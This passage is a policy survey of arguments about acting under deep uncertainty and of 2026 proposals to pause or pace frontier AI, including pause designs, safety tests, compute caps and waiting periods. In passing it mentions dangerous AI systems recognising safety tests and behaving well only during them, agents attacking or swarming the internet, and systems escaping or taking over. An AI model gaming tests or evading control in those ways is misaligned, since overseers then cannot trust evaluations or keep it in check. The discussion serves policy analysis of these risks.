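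Ben West (2026) offers a different reason for optimism in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, which treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. A person may know the relevant facts without having worked out all their implications. On this model, one can estimate and limit how much unawareness matters. The model applies better to oversights like compute overhang, which people could have worked out from what they already knew, than to discoveries that depend on new evidence.

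Jim Buhler, another shortlisted writer, asks at what point we stop being justified in preferring one action to another. Nearly everybody would refuse to press a button certain to kill everyone. The case for stopping a hostile superintelligence from trying to kill everyone is almost as clear, although humanity might survive the attempt and become more careful. The case for persuading a government to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is less clear, because the spending could alarm a rival or distract from AI. Buhler suspects that we lose this justification before we reach any choice people really face, but he cannot say exactly where.

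### Who chooses the interval?

DiGiovanni rejects precise probabilities because any particular number would be arbitrary, but the ends of an interval can be arbitrary too. In the first version of the safety example, suppose the benevolent human future could be worth anything from 1.5 to 2. The work then does good across the whole range, and the dominance rule favours it. If the range starts at 1.4 instead, the lowest total is −0.0002, and the rule no longer settles the choice. Nobody could confidently defend 1.4 over 1.5. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, similarly called the boundaries of the set of distributions "hopelessly fuzzy", though he thought one of the proposed alternatives had the same problem.

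Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objects that the dominance rule lets a single outlier block a verdict. If an act is better under 999 distributions and worse under one, the rule treats it like an act that is better under half of them and worse under the other half. Vinding would measure degrees of preference instead. One possible formula divides the difference between the midpoints of two acts' expected-value intervals by the sum of the intervals' half-widths. An act worth anywhere from −1 to 9, compared with one worth exactly 0, scores 4/5 = 0.8. A score of 1 or more means that the intervals do not overlap. The formula avoids the sudden change in verdict, but the score still depends on the intervals' endpoints. The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists two further essays against the dominance rule.

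Incomparability also exposes people to money pumps. Suppose a government prefers a well-funded pause to a poorly funded one but finds racing incomparable with either. It could abandon the well-funded pause to race, then stop racing and adopt the poorly funded pause. The dominance rule allows each switch, yet the government ends up with a worse pause than the one it gave up. DiGiovanni replies that the objection assumes each choice should ignore the options already given up. A government that remembered them could refuse the second switch. This is a reasonable answer for one careful person, but successive governments often undo each other's policies.

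In the winning essay, Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise credences and shows that they still rule out some acts. Suppose one has no idea whether a claim is true, so any probability from under 1% to over 99% is admissible. One act saves 100 lives if the claim is true, a second saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one life for certain. Neither of the first two dominates the third. But tossing a coin to choose between the first two saves 50 lives on average, however likely the claim is, so the coin toss dominates the third act.

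Thornley concludes that people should choose an act that is better than all others on at least one admissible distribution. A simple way to do that is to choose the act that looks best on one's best guess, so the advice for a clueless person is almost the same as the standard advice. Clifton thought this gave an act very little support. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best act on one distribution but terrible on another, where leaving to campaign for a pause would be best. Thornley also proposed a practical test for ruling out acts, but conceded, after a commenter found a flaw, that it did not work.

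### Why doing nothing is no safer

DiGiovanni's argument does not support the conclusion that people who cannot tell whether their work helps should stop. In the worked example, the safety work is better than doing nothing by 0.0058 in the first version and worse by 0.0122 in the second, so neither option dominates the other.

Letting the AI race continue has consequences as vast and poorly understood as those of a pause, so uncertainty about consequences does not favor doing nothing. Gathering more information before acting has the same problem, because it also affects AI development in ways that nobody can fully trace.

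The same reasoning applies to stopping other people from acting. Suppose a campaigner thinks a proposed pause could be either very good or very bad and wants to block it. On the distributions where the pause is very good, blocking it is very bad, so the campaigner cannot justify blocking it by pointing out that nobody has shown the pause to be beneficial.

*A case for ignoring unawareness*, by Toby Crisford, considers the response that if the argument is right, no choice is better than another, so people may as well assume it is wrong. Crisford finds some of DiGiovanni's answers convincing. People have reasons to act besides the total consequences, such as honesty and compassion, and those reasons could decide the matter if the consequences cannot. A safety researcher might stay in the job because of a promise to colleagues, or leave because the work requires misleading the public. Someone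 who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it has a reason to hold back, but it comes from that moral principle rather than from cluelessness.

One could also set aside the effects one is clueless about and decide based on the rest, which is called bracketing. DiGiovanni thinks this would arguably favour helping people in the near future. But it is unclear which effects to set aside. Even distributing bednets seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and DiGiovanni doubts that the best-justified forms of bracketing would give much guidance.

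## How can an intervention be designed so that a mistake costs little?

People who cannot tell whether an intervention will help can still choose a version that does less damage if they are wrong. For example, they can change how many people are able to make the mistake.

### When anyone can act alone

Suppose ten laboratories can each release a harmful technology. All ten want only what is best for the world, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release to be good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one laboratory releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

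*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) named this problem. When many well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, the actor who most overestimates its value takes it. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder may have overpaid, since everyone else valued the item less. Schubert (2022) gives the example of whoever introduced rabbits to Australia.

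The published version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes a principle that discourages people from acting alone in such cases. They could let the group decide, talk to the others first, or defer to them. But a group can also block good steps. The table shows what happens if ten actors vote and each has a 10% chance of misjudging any step, good or bad.

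| Approvals needed | Chance that a harmful step goes ahead | Chance that the group blocks a good step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 7% | almost 0 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 8 | almost 0 | 7% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 65% |

A rule between letting any one actor go ahead and letting any one actor block the rest is best here, but AI policy often sits at one of those extremes. A single company can train a dangerous model, and a single major country can make a worldwide pause fail by refusing to join. Voting also helps much less when everyone relies on the same mistaken premise, because then they are all wrong at once.

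*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and notes that people often invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else. Acting alone has sometimes been very valuable, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided on his own in 1983 that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already follow the crowd enough to cancel out the curse, in which case a further rule would make them too timid.

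According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, the unilateralist's curse does not affect every kind of agent, because an actor who understands it can allow for it. Suppose ten actors can each take a step, half of all possible steps are good, and each actor's judgement is right 90% of the time. An actor who judges a step to be good would normally be 90% confident. But their choice matters only if the other nine have all declined, and nine independent judgements against one make the odds about 43 million to one that the step is harmful. A careful actor would therefore hold back. If all ten reasoned this way, nobody would take a good step either, so sharing information works better than guessing what the others know.

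Companies that profit from AI have more reason to misjudge it than these imaginary laboratories. OpenAI accepts in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI, and wants democratic processes to decide it. The most optimistic developer would then no longer set the pace, but a government mistake would affect every developer at once.

### Three kinds of pause

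Bostrom compares three kinds of pause that differ in who decides.

| Kind of pause | How it can fail | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The front-runner spends its lead | The lead is too short to be useful | A competitor catches up |
| A government imposes a moratorium | Rules become pointless paperwork, or research moves to the military | The government lifts it, perhaps much too late |
| Countries agree on a ban | Some cheat or refuse to join, or enforcement becomes oppressive | The countries agree to end it, or it collapses, or it never ends |

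A pause by the leading developer needs no new law or inspectors, and a mistaken one ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the danger is obvious, that competitor may pause too. But Bostrom thinks it is unclear who is ahead now and that any lead is only a few months.

Moratoria and bans can last longer, so they can improve safety more but also do more damage. A government could limit the damage by letting developers proceed once they meet a safety standard. Bostrom considers this better than an outright ban in theory but doubts lawmakers could define the standard precisely enough. For two countries that are nearly level in AI development, he suggests a smaller measure in which both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. If the pause turned out to be a mistake, the countries would lose a known amount of time.

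Bostrom would pause late, between building a system capable of AGI and deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage, so hurrying to reach it can make sense. In one of his examples, developers would normally need five years to reach AGI, but the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

Hurrying like this would be a bad mistake if the expected burst of safety progress did not come. In most of Bostrom's models, all the danger from AI also comes from the launch, so a finished system adds none until someone launches it. In one version, the yearly death rate doubles once AGI is possible, for instance because near-AGI systems help people build biological weapons, and the best pause becomes shorter. Gan's model includes the danger from models a company already has, and its results mostly favour pausing early. A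 late pause is therefore much safer if the developer can keep the finished system from escaping or being stolen.

### Letting tests decide

A fixed launch date commits developers to launching even if the system looks dangerous, or to waiting even if it looks safe. In the version of Bostrom's model with safety tests, developers instead test the system again whenever research has cut its risk by another fifth, then decide whether to launch or keep working.

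Even a crude test can be very informative at first. The seven possible levels of risk in that model average 50%, and riskier systems fail the test more often. Without any improvement between tests, one pass lowers the expected risk from 50% to 20%, and one failure raises it to 80%. A second pass lowers it to 12% and a third to 9%. Later tests change the estimate much less because the developers have already nearly ruled out the worst systems.

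The policy depends on how well the tests detect danger. If dangerous systems recognised every test and behaved well during it, they would always pass, and developers who followed the policy would launch them early instead of waiting. A company with a rival close behind may also ignore a failed test.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study which rule works best when a government wants to slow a company that knows more about its technology than any regulator does. In their model, society learns whether a technology is safe both by scaling it up, which cannot be undone, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits.

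The company is more willing than society to take risks. Suppose, with invented figures, that scaling up brings society a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 20 if it is not. The company receives the whole gain but bears only a quarter of the loss. Society should go ahead only if the probability that the technology is safe is above two thirds, but the company will go ahead if it is above one third. At 60%, the company wants to proceed even though society would do better to wait.

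Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale the technology by each date. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in control, using only the evidence it has. As new evidence arrives, the regulator revises its plan for the next stage and adjusts the cap to match. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and chooses its own speed.

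They prove that no other rule in a very broad class, including taxes, has a better worst case across everything the company might know and all the risk-loving preferences it might have. The example shows the main idea. If the company goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator had planned. If it stays below the cap, it must believe that the technology is less than one third likely to be safe, and society would also want to hold back if it had the same information. The company's private knowledge can therefore make the result better than the regulator's plan but not worse on average.

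A second theorem shows that, among the rules with the best worst case, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. This matters because many rules that look good in advance become unattractive later, and a company that expects the regulator to give way can exploit that. The results still hold if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer.

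The guarantee protects society from what the company knows and wants, but not from a regulator who misreads the evidence. The model has only one company, so slowing down never gives anyone else the lead, and it assumes that the government can enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. They also think that, in hindsight, the 2023 letter calling for a pause was premature, since stronger models have done no great harm and have taught researchers a great deal. That supports loosening or tightening the limit over time rather than fixing it in advance.

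### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The AI Futures Project responded in August with four options for regulating American companies:

1. A temporary pause on making the best models more capable. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.
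2. Minimum shares of computing power, perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work, so they would gain little by disguising capability research as safety research.
3. A rule that companies may use only older models to help with AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
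4. A limit on risk, for instance a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, with outside assessors to judge whether a company is below it.

The government would start with the simplest option, move to either the second or the third, and work towards the fourth. The second is closest to an adaptive speed limit, because the government would regularly measure AI capabilities and adjust the shares. The fourth targets the danger directly but relies on subjective estimates, so an incompetent or malicious government could do more harm with it. If the limit were 1% a month, even a company that obeyed it perfectly would run a risk of about 11% over a year.

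In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a simpler version for the same group. Companies would use at most 15% of their computing power for capability research, compared with 64% in an example from the paper. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They expect this to be too little to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

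Any such limit fails if a company can do forbidden research on unmonitored chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies first report how they use their computing power and let independent auditors check the reports. Reporting and auditing would slow nobody down, so they would do little harm if the case for slowing turned out to be wrong.

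Dario Amodei's September essay, written from inside an AI company, proposes a three-step plan. Amodei had become convinced that AI was improving much faster because it was helping to build its successors. The attack by OpenAI's agents also worried him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as supervisors do in some banks. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

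Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Evaluators can discover that a company is breaking its promises, but the plan does not slow anyone down until the second step. In a commentary on Amodei's essay, Stephen Downes doubted that the measures matched the danger. He also cited an earlier Anthropic statement that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing.

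The sequel of 30 November sets out principles for a law. Amodei wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company could not use a much stronger model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it, and a government agency could extend the wait. The fifth principle is to pace the frontier by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

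Anthropic is also trying a 14-day version of the waiting period, and it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, the company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment for its next generation of models, and no incident had prompted the delay.

### How much time would they buy?

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues. The AI Futures Project estimates that the other measures postpone dangerous capabilities for longer. The last column of the table applies the learning rate Gan assumes, at which a month of safety research removes about 8.3% of later hazard. That column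 leaves out any danger added by waiting.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Later hazard removed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | under 1% |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | 2 weeks | 4% |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 2 months | 16% |
| 15% cap on capability research | 1 year | 64% |

For the waiting periods, the delay refers to when AI fully automates AI research. They would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work for longer, by about four weeks for the shorter period and 3.5 to 5 months for the longer one. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer period generously assumes that the period covers every small improvement to a model from January 2027.

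Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" and Lifland estimates a few days, but these are compatible because Amodei is describing Anthropic's next model and Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous. Lifland's estimate leaves out some of the benefit. Better security for the next model is useful even if later models arrive on schedule, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

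Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risk very small, and he says little about international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risk that small would take many years of slowing down. America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to get more time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international deal. Lifland's plan would delay the benefits of superintelligence for little gain if researchers could make it safe within a year or two, but Amodei's wouldn't give them enough time if they need ten years.

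Mowshowitz (2026) similarly criticizes Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* for asserting, without argument, that careful work will make AI safe. Mowshowitz strongly supports other parts of the essay, including letting states pass stricter laws than the federal one and keeping companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

### Which of them fail gently?

The proposals differ in how easily somebody could correct a mistake.

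| Proposal | How easy to reverse | What triggers it | What ends it | Exposure to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | Very easy | The company's own standard | The company's judgement, in January at the earliest | Very small |
| Embedded evaluators | Easy | Nothing, they are always there | Nothing | Small, unless secrets leak |
| Waiting period | Easy | Each much stronger model | The calendar, unless an agency extends it | Moderate |
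| Minimum shares or 15% cap | Easy | A start date, then measured capabilities | A more durable system replaces it | High if it lasts longer than the lead |
| Temporary national pause | Easy in law, harder in politics | A government decision | Another government decision | High |
| Risk limit | Fairly easy | The assessors' estimates | Evidence that the risk has fallen | High if only one country adopts it |
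| Immediate pause and a deal with China | Hard once a deal is in force | Concern about present AI | Confidence in safety, or failed talks | High until there is a deal |

The waiting period has the clearest start and end, so a mistaken one would delay each model for a limited time. But it slows progress most near the end, when Gan's results suggest that delay is most dangerous. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) suggests combining it with a cap on computing power, which slows research immediately.

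Anthropic's delay is easy to reverse partly because it has so little effect. If it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, competitors gain no more time than that. A year's delay would do much more for safety but could use up the whole American lead, which Amodei estimates is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that this lead in months is the wrong measure, because the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over AI research, more chips increasingly mean more researchers. If American companies used 15% of their computing power for capability research and Chinese companies used 64%, the Americans would still use about twice as much (1.35 units to 0.64, where one unit is China's total computing power). But Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its chips while the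 United States cannot. If four American companies split the 1.35 units equally, each would have 0.34, about half of what a single Chinese project could use. A cap is therefore much riskier for the United States if its companies must keep their research separate.

An agreement with China to limit AI development would remove much of this exposure. In a footnote to the sequel, Amodei welcomes a White House move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this is a much smaller step than a joint limit.

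### Building the brakes first

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, separates developing the ability to slow AI down, which he calls "building the brakes", from deciding to use it. He argues that anyone who accepts that humanity might survive only by restraining AI, but opposes restraint anyway, is in effect planning to die if restraint proves necessary. A country that develops this ability can decide later whether to use it, and may never have to.

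Carlsmith thinks this is feasible partly because advanced AI needs so many chips from a very specific supply chain. But a mechanism that can only halt AI development is badly designed. He distinguishes "red-lighting" (halting progress) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe enough). If governments negotiate only the halt at first, and it does not hold everywhere for long, they will soon need a way to approve new systems and will have to devise one in a hurry. Carlsmith worries about the concentration of power, and also that restraint could unwisely give ground to authoritarian countries.

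*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends a milder version, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate competently later. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) lists similar measures. One is for American officials to use their existing talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. Such preparations could help a pause begin sooner and work better, unless AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, in which case they will have wasted some officials' time.

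Preparation fails if governments wait too long to use it. In Gan's model, half of the progress comes in the last three months of an eighteen-month period, so a legislature that waited for clear evidence and then debated for six months would be too late. It could avoid this by passing a law in advance, with limits that take effect when measured capabilities reach a threshold and expire unless the legislature renews them. If the threshold were too low, the unnecessary delay would end when the limits expired, but a threshold set too high could still leave no time to stop.
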